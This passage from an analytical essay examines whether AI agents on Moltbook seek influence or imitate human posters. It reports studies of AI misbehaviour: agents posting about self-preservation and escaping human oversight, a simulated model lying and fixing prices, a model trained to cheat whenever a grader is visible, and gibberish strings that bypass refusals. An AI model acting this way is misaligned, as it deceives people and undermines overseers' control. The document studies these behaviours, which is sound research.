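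#### What post-training adds

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, addressed this gap with their persona selection model on 23 February 2026, less than four weeks after Moltbook opened. They claim that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, we can predict what an AI assistant will do mostly by asking what this character would do.

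Their strongest evidence comes from training models on narrow tasks. When researchers trained models to put security holes in code, the models also began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The link may not be obvious, but a person who quietly sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then a sign of obedience. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

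Other evidence comes from assistants' everyday behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These slips make sense if the model builds its Assistant partly out of human characters. Studies of models' internal activity also find that models represent the Assistant much as they represent characters from the training text.

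Marks and colleagues also list evidence that seems to point the other way. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, then corrected itself. Some strings of gibberish make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. No ordinary human character behaves like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly, as a drunk or misinformed author might. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic errors, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal.

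Another of their experiments shows that post-trained models are more than pure predictors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it dislikes. When the model continued the user's text, the coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88% of the time and on the side for the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this is a sign of agency outside the Assistant or only of the Assistant's preferences affecting other text.

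If the persona selection model is roughly right, most agents on Moltbook were playing a version of a helpful professional who had joined a forum. That would fit the LinkedIn tone of posts like Ronin's rather well, since professionals who want to sound useful in public often write that way.

### Who applied this to Moltbook

In Moltbook's first days, Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that models should be unusually good at simulating Reddit users because they had learned from so much of Reddit, and that a site built like Reddit would bring this out. He pointed to r/SubredditSimulator, a Reddit forum where bots imitated the posts of other Reddit forums long before Moltbook. The original bots strung words together according to how often one followed another. Nobody thinks those bots wanted status, yet they produced recognisable Reddit posts, so a page can look like a status contest even when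 no poster is seeking status.

Alexander saw Moltbook as new because its agents were "playing themselves". They simulated AI agents with certain jobs and experiences, which many of them really had. He found one agent that reminded an Indonesian family to pray five times a day and commented on other agents' posts from an Islamic perspective. He doubted that it had a religion, but thought its work had put it in an Islamic frame of mind until its context changed. Context could also affect the language of comments. About half the comments under a popular post in Chinese were in Chinese and half were in English, apparently because some agents had switched to the language of the post while others kept to their default.

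A few agents imitated people so closely that they wrote as if they were, or had once been, human. Astral Codex Ten quotes some that referred to humanity as "we", and one that described rereading a science fiction novel "as an AI", as though it had first read the book as something else. An agent that had carefully worked out how to impress other AIs would have little reason to make this mistake.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, emphasised fiction more than Reddit. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted on 31 January, he wrote that Moltbook was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs". He expected coordinated storylines with very weird results, and thought it would be hard to separate anything real from role-play. A week later he told the Associated Press that models had learned from both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI. In Huamani (2026), *Moltbook,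 the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, he predicts that an agent sent to Moltbook will write something like "a Reddit comment with AI tropes". This describes the $SHIPYARD manifesto well, since its title is written to attract upvotes and its text is about rebellion.

Vijoy Pandey of Outshift, part of Cisco, was more dismissive. Business Today quotes him as saying that the agents were "pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors". *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports his view that the agents had no shared goals and that connecting millions of them does not by itself produce intelligence. Even if he is right about shared goals, a single agent could still have a goal of its own, just as influencers can each want to be the most popular without sharing a goal.

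Alexander, Mollick and Pandey interpreted posts they had read, and none of them ran a controlled comparison. Alexander asked his own agent whether its posts were sincere or imitation, and it answered that they were probably a mixture. He recognised that the same question applies to this answer, because it is also text from the same model.

### Agents on a copy of 4chan

Within days of Moltbook's launch, people and their agents built similar sites that parodied other parts of the internet. MoltCities imitated the home-made web pages of the 1990s, MoltHub imitated a pornography site, and AgentChan imitated 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for slurs and cruelty. These sites are a rough natural experiment because they put similar agents in settings with different norms of behaviour.

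Alexander wondered how much of the behaviour on Moltbook came from the implicit prompt of being on Reddit, and he took the copycat sites to suggest "a middle ground". Astral Codex Ten reports that the agents on AgentChan correctly used greentext, a 4chan format in which people tell a story in short green lines that each begin with an arrow, but weren't especially offensive. The agents on MoltHub weren't especially pornographic either.

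This was one reader's impression of a few pages, without any counts. If it is accurate, a page can change an agent's format much more easily than its character. Post-training discourages slurs and pornography. It probably does much less to discourage asking for followers, which is harmless in most settings and which marketing staff ask assistants to help with every day. So the agents may have imitated the self-promotion on human forums without the cruelty. Alternatively, developers may have removed much of 4chan from the training text, leaving the agents more familiar with its format than its content.

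### How much depends on the model

If the page and the persona fully determined an agent's behaviour, the choice of model would make little difference. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested something close to this in October. They built a small simulated social network and gave its agents the names, biographies and sample posts of real Moltbook agents. Five modest-sized open models, each from a different developer, took turns playing these personas.

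An agent's model mattered more than its persona. Roytburg and Ippolito could identify an agent's model from word choice alone 92% of the time, and its persona 33% of the time, which is still 14 times better than chance because there were so many personas. When four different models shared a network, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post received, and the persona explained 5.6%. Agents that ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got about 1.4 times their fair share of comments.

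In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, persona files changed the length of posts far more than the choice of model did. Those files contained orders, such as to speak rarely, whereas Roytburg and Ippolito's personas were mostly examples to imitate. The results may differ because models seem to follow an instruction about style more reliably than they take on a personality from examples.

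These results count against a simple version of the imitation explanation, in which any model on a Reddit-like page writes like a Reddit user. They fit better with the persona selection model, because each developer's post-training produces a somewhat different default character, which still shows in what the model writes on such a page. Neither experiment measured self-promotion, so the page may still affect boasting more than it affects word choice.

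The simulation is also relevant to the feedback loop in the worked example. Its feed favoured posts with many comments, which could have let popular agents pull further ahead. But gpt-oss-20b's lead appeared in the first quarter of the runs and then shrank slightly. However, Roytburg and Ippolito had shuffled the feed a little to prevent herding, and Moltbook may have had no such protection.

### What the explanation predicts

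The imitation explanation makes several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Agents should promote themselves less if the same audience and rewards come in a different format, for example as entries in a shared laboratory notebook.
- New agents should promote themselves from the start, without first finding out that it works.
- Agents should copy useless habits along with useful ones, such as apologising for a late reply when nobody was waiting.
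- If someone runs the same model many times from the same neutral context, its ambitions should vary. One run might ask for followers, and the next might describe a software bug.

The clearest evidence against imitation would be an agent that repeatedly gained influence by methods that suited the peculiarities of a site full of AIs and had no counterpart in human text. It would also count against imitation if an agent kept working towards a larger following during unrelated tasks, such as sorting its operator's invoices, when nothing in its context suggested social media. If a model trained without influencers' posts promoted itself just as much as other models, imitation of influencers would be very unlikely to explain its behaviour.

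Human influencers check which posts did well and write more like them, and a faithful copy of an influencer would too, so the same behaviour in an agent is only limited evidence against imitation. Janus's thesis allows for this, since a predictor can portray a character who pursues a goal skilfully. An agent that copies only the style of influencers' posts is easy to distinguish from one that seeks influence, but the distinction is much harder to draw when the model plays a character who wants followers and chooses each action to gain them.

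### Does "it learned this from text" explain anything?

A sceptic could object that imitation doesn't explain why agents boast, because it would explain modesty equally well. A language model learns nearly everything from text, including arithmetic and chess, and it has learned from text by both boastful and modest people.

An agent that seeks influence might also have learned how from text, so the presence of Reddit in the training data doesn't favour imitation over influence-seeking. The two explanations differ on what controls the behaviour now. The amount of self-promotion should depend on what kind of document the agent seems to be writing if it is imitating, and on what it can gain if it is seeking influence. An experimenter can test this by changing one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

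There is also a risk of fitting the story to the result. If models trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, a defender of the persona selection model could have explained that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than evil. The bird names are more convincing, because it is difficult to think of a character who uses nineteenth-century bird names and is especially likely to live in the present.

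Agents on AgentChan did not post slurs, as they would have if they copied whatever site they were on. Imitation can still explain their behaviour if post-training filters what they imitate. But then, on any site, agents should drop the human habits that developers train against and keep the ones that developers ignore. They should boast freely on a copy of LinkedIn, and much less on a copy of a forum where human users look down on boasting, even if votes are worth just as much there.

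## What would it mean for an agent to seek influence as a goal?

An agent that seeks influence on a forum where users dislike boasting should work out what earns respect there, perhaps patient answers to beginners' questions, and post that instead. Whether an agent seeks influence depends on how it chooses what to do. We can't tell from the style of a post alone, because an agent could write a manifesto out of habit or a modest bug report to gain followers.

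### Choosing actions for their effect

An agent seeks influence as a goal if it picks actions for their expected effect on its influence, and picks different actions when that effect changes. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is automatic and responds little to the value of the outcome (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*). *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

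MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn goal-directedness into a number. On their definition, behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it optimises for that goal. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese gives a move towards it a probability of 0.8 and a move away 0.2. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for random guessing:

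(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, while one that moves at random scores 0.

We can apply the same calculation to an imaginary forum agent that chooses between a boast and a bug report on each visit, and knows which will earn more votes that day:

| Agent | Score if boasts pay on half of visits | Score if boasts pay on every visit |
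|---|---|---|
| Always boasts | 0 | 0.69 |
| Picks what pays on 80% of visits | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always picks what pays | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If boasting always wins votes, an agent with a fixed habit of boasting is indistinguishable from one that cares only about votes. We can tell them apart only when something else starts to win more votes. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can calculate their score from observation alone, because it depends on what other behaviour would have achieved. Even a complete archive of Moltbook therefore wouldn't be enough to calculate it.

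An agent that adapts to its feed may still be imitating. If bug reports top the feed, a model that continues the page will write more bug reports, whether or not it is seeking votes. A convincing test therefore has to change what a post achieves without changing how the page looks, and give the agent some way to learn of the change.

A test for this goal also has to specify what counts as influence. An agent might ignore karma but care a great deal about how many others install its software, and a study of karma would miss that goal. A measure can also be so close to the behaviour that it explains nothing, as in "the agent boasted because it wanted to write a boast." MacDermott and colleagues note that almost any system looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal is to do exactly what it does, so measuring a language model against its own text isn't very informative.

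### What measurements have found so far

Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate how willing a model is to pursue a goal from how able it is to reach it. Their score compares a model's result with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower, a model's measuring and planning skills are good enough to build an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm one. It scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

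In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with toy blocks. The models could learn the blocks' heights only through unreliable measurements, which they were free to repeat. Every model took fewer measurements when it had a tower to build than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Prompting the models to "really go for it" helped, but they still fell short.

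The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that some models pursue whatever goal they have more persistently than others. On Moltbook, this could make two agents told to "go viral" behave very differently. But Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, so we can't infer from their results whether a model brings a goal of its own. The models they tested are also much older than those on Moltbook.

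A more recent experiment shows how easily an observer can credit an agent with the wrong goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67% of the time and reached the exit 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key.

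Karma could work like the useless key. A model has read about countless games and websites where a rising score is good, so it may pursue points that do nothing for it. An agent that collects karma may therefore not be seeking influence. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model they studied and found a rough map of the maze and traces of planned moves. They argue that researchers need this kind of evidence as well as behaviour.

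Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They give the example of a mouse whose behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The problem gets harder with a second mouse. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. On their view, a goal-directedness score only measures how well a certain formal model fits a system.

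This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number for Moltbook, where thousands of agents react to each other, but it matters less for comparing explanations. We can still ask whether "it seeks followers" predicts an agent's next move better than "it writes what usually appears on such a page", even if neither describes exactly what the agent wants.

### Three places where the goal could lie

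An agent can meet the definition of influence-seeking in at least three ways:

- The operator orders it to gain influence, and it adjusts its posts to carry out the order.
- The model plays a character who wants influence, such as an influencer or a politician.
- The model itself favours actions that increase its influence, whichever character it plays and whatever its orders are.

An agent can pursue a goal with great determination because an operator told it to. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, chose to fix prices with other sellers and lie in negotiations. An agent told to "go viral" could be just as calculating in seeking followers. But if it drops the campaign when told to sort invoices instead, the goal came from the operator.

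An agent can imitate people and seek influence at the same time when the goal belongs to a character it is playing. To continue a story about an ambitious person, a model has to work out what that person would do to get ahead. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story written by the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which David wants the same job as his former colleague Linda and gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that plays an influencer on Moltbook also has to work out what its character would do to get ahead, but the other characters are real accounts and the votes arrive through a real interface.

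Such an agent seeks influence because it imitates someone who does, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it is doing. The dispute is over whether models favour influence across all their characters, and how stable an ambitious character is once a model has begun to play it.

How long an ambition lasts depends partly on the software. If the ambition is in the persona file, OpenClaw supplies it again in every session, and the agent may campaign for months. If it came only from reading boastful posts, it should disappear when the agent switches to another task, such as managing its operator's calendar, unless the agent has written it into its memory files. An agent that notes "I am building a movement" after one visit will read the note before the next, so a temporary role can become a lasting one without any change to the model.

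Training can also give a model a tendency that appears only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, learned to cheat on other graded tasks. On tasks without grades, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

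This tendency belongs to the model, since training put it there, but it doesn't show in everything the model does. A similar tendency to chase scores could lead an agent to campaign on Moltbook, which has a leaderboard on its homepage, and to show no interest in influence elsewhere. Nobody has shown that models treat karma as a grade, though it seems plausible that some would.

### Could there be a goal outside the character?

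Marks and colleagues discuss at length whether all of an assistant's agency comes from its persona, because their persona selection model is much more useful if it does. They define agency as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

One extreme view compares the model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. On this view, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant character as a mask, so an agent could gather followers for reasons that aren't part of its character. The opposite view compares the model to a computer's operating system, which runs the character and has no stake in what happens to that character. Any ambition would then belong to the character, and a new persona file should remove it.

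There are also possibilities in between. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn a simple routine that tries one character after another until the user responds. Marks and colleagues call this a router. The whole system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal. On Moltbook, it might look like an agent that switches from philosopher to rebel to salesman until something gets a response. Marks and colleagues expect a router's goal to be easy to guess from its training, and think it may not carry over to very different situations.

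A router could deceive people even without playing a dishonest character. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It may learn to play Alice as a liar, or it may learn to switch to Bob for those questions, who truthfully says he doesn't know.

The goal could also be part of a story the model is writing, in which power slowly corrupts a helpful assistant that never planned to seek it. If a forum full of AIs reads like the opening of a novel about a machine uprising, some agent will end up playing the leader. This would explain why several agents declared themselves king within minutes of each other, even if none of them had a lasting wish to rule.

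#### The evidence, and some replies

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of a model's agency comes from the characters it plays. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that a model already has, and playing characters is an ability it can easily reuse. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But goals don't have to come from human examples. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no characters to copy.

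The direct evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a data file. A model with strong goals of its own would have little reason to drop them whenever the formatting changed. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a chat, it changed the subject every time. Together with its biased coin flips, this suggests that at least some preferences affect text outside the assistant's own turns. These may just be the assistant's preferences carrying over into other text, and neither test involved influence.

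Some readers replied that the distinction between model and character will break down. They expect that as developers add more reinforcement learning, training will distort the original character until it no longer resembles anyone in the human text. The model would still have only one source of goals, but knowing about human characters would no longer help much in predicting them. This seems to describe heavily trained models better than the idea of a separate agent hidden behind a character. It also makes the question harder to test, because a model seeking power as a distorted character might behave the same way as one seeking power as something separate.

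Another reply points to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that formed unhealthy attachments with some users. If no human text contains such relationships, the model must have learned to create them from training that rewarded engagement. But human writing describes many flatterers, seducers and cult leaders, so the model could have learned the behavior from them instead.

### Where a goal of influence could come from

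Influence helps with many other goals. An agent with followers can get its questions answered, its software tested and its warnings heard. The agent Rosa made this argument openly when it asked for followers as insurance against losing its memory. However, the argument gives an agent a reason to seek influence only when influence helps with that agent's own goals. An agent with a token to sell gains a lot from karma, while one that looks after its operator's email gains almost nothing.

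It is difficult to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it seeks influence as a means or an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its real goal only through an intermediate step, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed at that step as at the goal. For example, if an agent can promote a token only by gaining followers, assuming it wants followers will predict its behaviour at least as well as assuming it wants sales. To find out which it wants, someone would have to give it another way to sell the token and see whether it still seeks followers.

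An agent might also begin by seeking influence as a means and come to seek it as an end. During training, a model may at first reason that attention will help it complete a task. If attention nearly always helps, that reasoning is unnecessary, and training may favour a model that skips it and seeks attention directly. The model would then keep seeking attention even when it doesn't help. This is a hypothesis, and no experiment has shown it happening with influence.

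#### Reinforcement learning

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how reinforcement learning can shift models from imitating their training text to choosing actions by their outcomes. Its models play a game in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer sometimes works better. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the two tools, following the pattern in their training text. Afterwards, they switched more often where switching helped and stopped switching where it didn't.

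This worked only if the models tried the hammer often enough to see it succeed. When 1 in 23 decisions in the training text was a switch, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When switches were rarer, training strengthened the old habit. Human text contains so many ways to win attention that a model would probably try some of them during training, but it would learn to rely on them only if they succeeded.

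Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with success. In a simple simulation where reward depended on the quality of an action, traits became more common if they correlated with high quality and rarer if they correlated with poor quality.

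As an invented example, suppose a fifth of a model's answers have a self-important tone, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time, because the model tends to sound important when it is right. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their success, the self-important share rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten, even though the tone never helped an answer succeed. A model trained like this would sound ambitious, but it wouldn't have influence as a goal.

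A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to work out what earns reward and then do that. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this strategy takes over. Training reinforces a habit that suits one kind of task only on that kind of task, but it can reinforce reward-seeking on every task. So the more varied the training is, the more likely reward-seeking is to take over, even if it was rare to begin with. In the toy model, multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking.

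Reward in training isn't the same as influence over other agents, though. A reward-seeking model would chase karma only if it treated karma as a sign of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also limits its conclusions to the coding tasks it tested. These theories make influence-seeking on Moltbook more plausible, but they don't show that it occurred there.

#### Training on an audience's approval

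Developers could create a more direct route by training a model on what an audience likes. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their social media task, a model wrote pairs of posts about a news article. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty users with different personas, who commented on each pair and chose a favourite.

One training method taught the model to reproduce the winning posts and the reasoning that preceded them. The other method also taught it to predict the users' comments. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for evaluation, and had GPT-4o check the new posts for harmful content. The social media results were:

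| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

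Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. In one case, the death toll from a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, was at least 78 in the article but 80 in the trained model's post. Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell, so winning an audience doesn't always require less honesty. Still, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across this task and two others, on sales and elections, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the sales task, real people also preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

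The experiment shows that audience approval can change what a model writes, but not that the model acquired a goal. Both methods train the model to copy its own posts that won approval, which may leave it with a habit of writing dramatic posts. To find out whether it has a goal, someone would have to give the trained model an audience that prefers dry posts, tell it so, and see whether it adapts. Moltbook's votes also didn't train the models behind its agents in this way. An agent can read its karma and make notes about it, but OpenClaw doesn't retrain the model.

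### A count of power-seeking posts

The most direct claim that Moltbook's agents sought influence comes from PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, an analysis of the site's first days. PropensityLabs, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous tendencies, defines power-seeking as actively trying to gain or keep influence "in ways not intended by its designers". It had Google's Gemini read the 1,000 most upvoted posts and flag proposals or actions to gain influence on the site itself. Gemini flagged 93 posts in five categories:

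| Category | What it covers | Flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Governance capture | Changing the site's rules to give agents more authority, setting up hierarchies that agents control | 55 |
| Resource seeking | Seeking moderator rights, control of submolts, access to the site's programming interface, or ways to build karma | 16 |
| Autonomy seeking | Reducing human oversight, avoiding moderation | 8 |
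| Self-preservation | Resisting bans or deletion, making an account persist | 7 |
| Concealment | Codes and encryption to hide from humans | 7 |

The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others and twice as many comments. Their 65 authors were 0.52% of all authors on the site but received 64.3% of all upvotes and 11.9% of all comments. PropensityLabs concluded that power-seeking was a way to become popular.

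The agent Senator_Tommy wrote 23% of the flagged posts. Its self-description began "I am the system. The system is inevitable" and promised rewards to early adopters. It recruited for "the Coalition", which was supposed to let agents coordinate without human oversight and had its own submolt. One post proposed Project Nexus, a shared pool of computing resources that would free agents from human limits. Another, "Why I Stopped Asking If I'm Real", began as philosophy and ended by inviting readers to join.

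#### What the count can support

PropensityLabs chose the posts by their votes, so the sample can't show how common power-seeking was on Moltbook. It also can't show that power-seeking earns votes, because it contains no unpopular posts for comparison, and there could be thousands of manifestos that nobody upvoted.

The 64.3% is even less informative. Any group of authors from the top 1,000 posts will have far more upvotes than the average agent, and a few accounts with inflated votes, like Shellraiser's, could supply most of the total. If 0.52% of authors earned 64.3% of the upvotes, each would have over 300 times as many as the average other author. But PropensityLabs also reports a much more modest difference, with flagged agents having only about twice as much karma as unflagged ones. It probably made this comparison among agents with popular posts, or used medians.

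The categories also include ordinary behaviour. Ways to build karma count as resource seeking, although Moltbook displays a karma leaderboard. PropensityLabs's signs of autonomy seeking include tests that only an AI can pass, but Moltbook's owners introduced such a test themselves. PropensityLabs also says that one flagged post seems at first to be good vibes but has a desire for autonomy underneath.

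One of its examples of a secret language is a line of runes that spells out, letter by letter, the English words "The swarm has arrived join the collective". A human could decode this in a few minutes, so it hides very little and works better as a recruitment slogan.

A more fundamental problem is that Gemini labeled only the text of posts, while the definition of power-seeking depends on what an agent is trying to do and what its designers intended. A post that calls on agents to seize control looks the same whether an operator dictated it, a model wrote it as science fiction, or an agent calculated that it would attract followers. PropensityLabs reports no check of Gemini's labels against human readers, and even perfect labels would not distinguish these cases.

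It is more revealing that most authors had only one flagged post. Senator_Tommy wrote about 21, which leaves 72 for the other 64 authors, so at least 56 of them must have had exactly one. An agent pursuing influence over time should return to the subject, although some of these agents may have tried again in posts that never reached the top 1,000. We would expect a single manifesto from a model that sometimes adopts a dramatic role and then drops it.

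PropensityLabs also looked for contagion, where agents exposed to power-seeking posts start writing them too, and saw no sign of it. It gives no numbers or method, so this is weak evidence. If the finding is right, it counts slightly against the idea that boastful feeds make agents boastful. It doesn't favour influence-seeking either, because an agent that wanted influence and saw manifestos get votes would have a good reason to write one.

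Senator_Tommy is the best candidate for an agent with a lasting goal, since it kept returning to the same project and directed readers to a community under its own name. But a few lines in a persona file would produce the same persistence. To tell whether a goal or a persona file explains the behavior, we would need to know whether Senator_Tommy changed its approach when recruitment failed or kept making the same appeal.

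## Do networks of agents behave like the human networks they are said to copy?

Outsiders can't read Senator_Tommy's persona file, but they can see who replied to its posts and how many votes it received. Researchers have used public records like these to compare Moltbook as a whole with human social networks. If agents behave like people on Reddit, we might expect thousands of them to produce a similar network, with a few celebrities, long arguments, and regulars who know each other.

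The imitation explanation clearly predicts that agents' posts will look human, but it's much less clear that it predicts human-looking networks. A model that continues a page convincingly should get right whatever is visible on the page, such as the tone of a comment. But a friendship or a feud develops over weeks and across many pages, and an agent sees only a few of them at a time.

The Moltbook data below come from different periods between late January and early October 2026. They don't show which models ran the accounts, though Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the most common in the first weeks.

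### Unequal attention that soon fades

On Reddit, most posts get few comments and a tiny number get thousands. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in something like human height. Moltbook has heavy tails too. In the October version of their paper, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia first removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These were only 0.8% of posts but held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

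A power law fitted to the remaining posts with at least 100 comments has an exponent of 2.22, so each doubling of the number of comments cuts the number of posts that reach it by a factor of about 2.3. The exponents cited for Reddit, 1.7 to 1.9, give a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, so very large discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. A lognormal curve, which eventually falls faster than a power law, fits the whole period better.

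Attention to posts also fades much as earlier researchers found on Twitter. The percentage by which a post's comments grow in any half-hour is roughly inversely proportional to the post's age. A ten-hour-old post's percentage growth is therefore about a tenth of a one-hour-old post's, or a seventeenth on the fitted curve, which is slightly steeper. Posts from seven months followed much the same pattern.

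The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one agent has everything. If 1% of agents shared all the votes equally, it would be 0.99. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes from 28 January to 8 February. Cheating may have contributed to the upvote figure, because Moltbook left its votes unsecured until 1 February. But *Form Without Function*, which uses data up to 9 March, gives 0.90 for upvotes in one passage and 0.93 in another.

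Replies were less concentrated than votes. Hou and Ji (2026) found in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all replies up to 2 February.

### Replies, threads and votes

Reciprocity is the share of links that are returned. If Ann and Bob reply to each other and Ann also replies to Carl, two of the three links are returned, so reciprocity is 67%. Estimates for Moltbook range from about 1% to the 19.7% that Holtz (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*.

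| Study | Period in 2026 | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | A comment directly on another agent's post | About 1% |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | An interaction with another agent | 3.3% |
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | A reply to another agent's post or comment | 19.7% |

Differences in definitions and dates probably explain much of this range. Price and colleagues had no data on replies to comments, so they didn't count an agent as replying when it answered a commenter under its own post. Holtz's data end on the morning of 31 January, when the site was still small and two agents were more likely to meet again.

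The human figures also vary. *Form Without Function* cites 22% for Twitter and 30–60% for Reddit, but the Twitter figure describes users who follow each other, which takes much less effort than a conversation.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by applying the same method to both kinds of site. It compares Moltbook up to 31 July with an equally long period on Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Moltbook's comments mostly formed one-way patterns, like broadcasts, while Reddit had more mutual exchanges and chains of replies. The difference in reciprocity is therefore real, though its size is uncertain.

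Their totals also suggest a reason that replies often go unreturned, since an account that never comments can't return one. Only 25% of the accounts active on Moltbook ever commented, compared with 41% on Reddit, but those that did averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit. Price and colleagues also found that the median account was visibly active for less than two and a half minutes.

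Moltbook's communities were less distinct too. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the meaning of each community's post titles with its name, and found that the titles became less related to the name over time. According to *Form Without Function*, the chess community discussed many subjects but not chess.

#### Shallow threads

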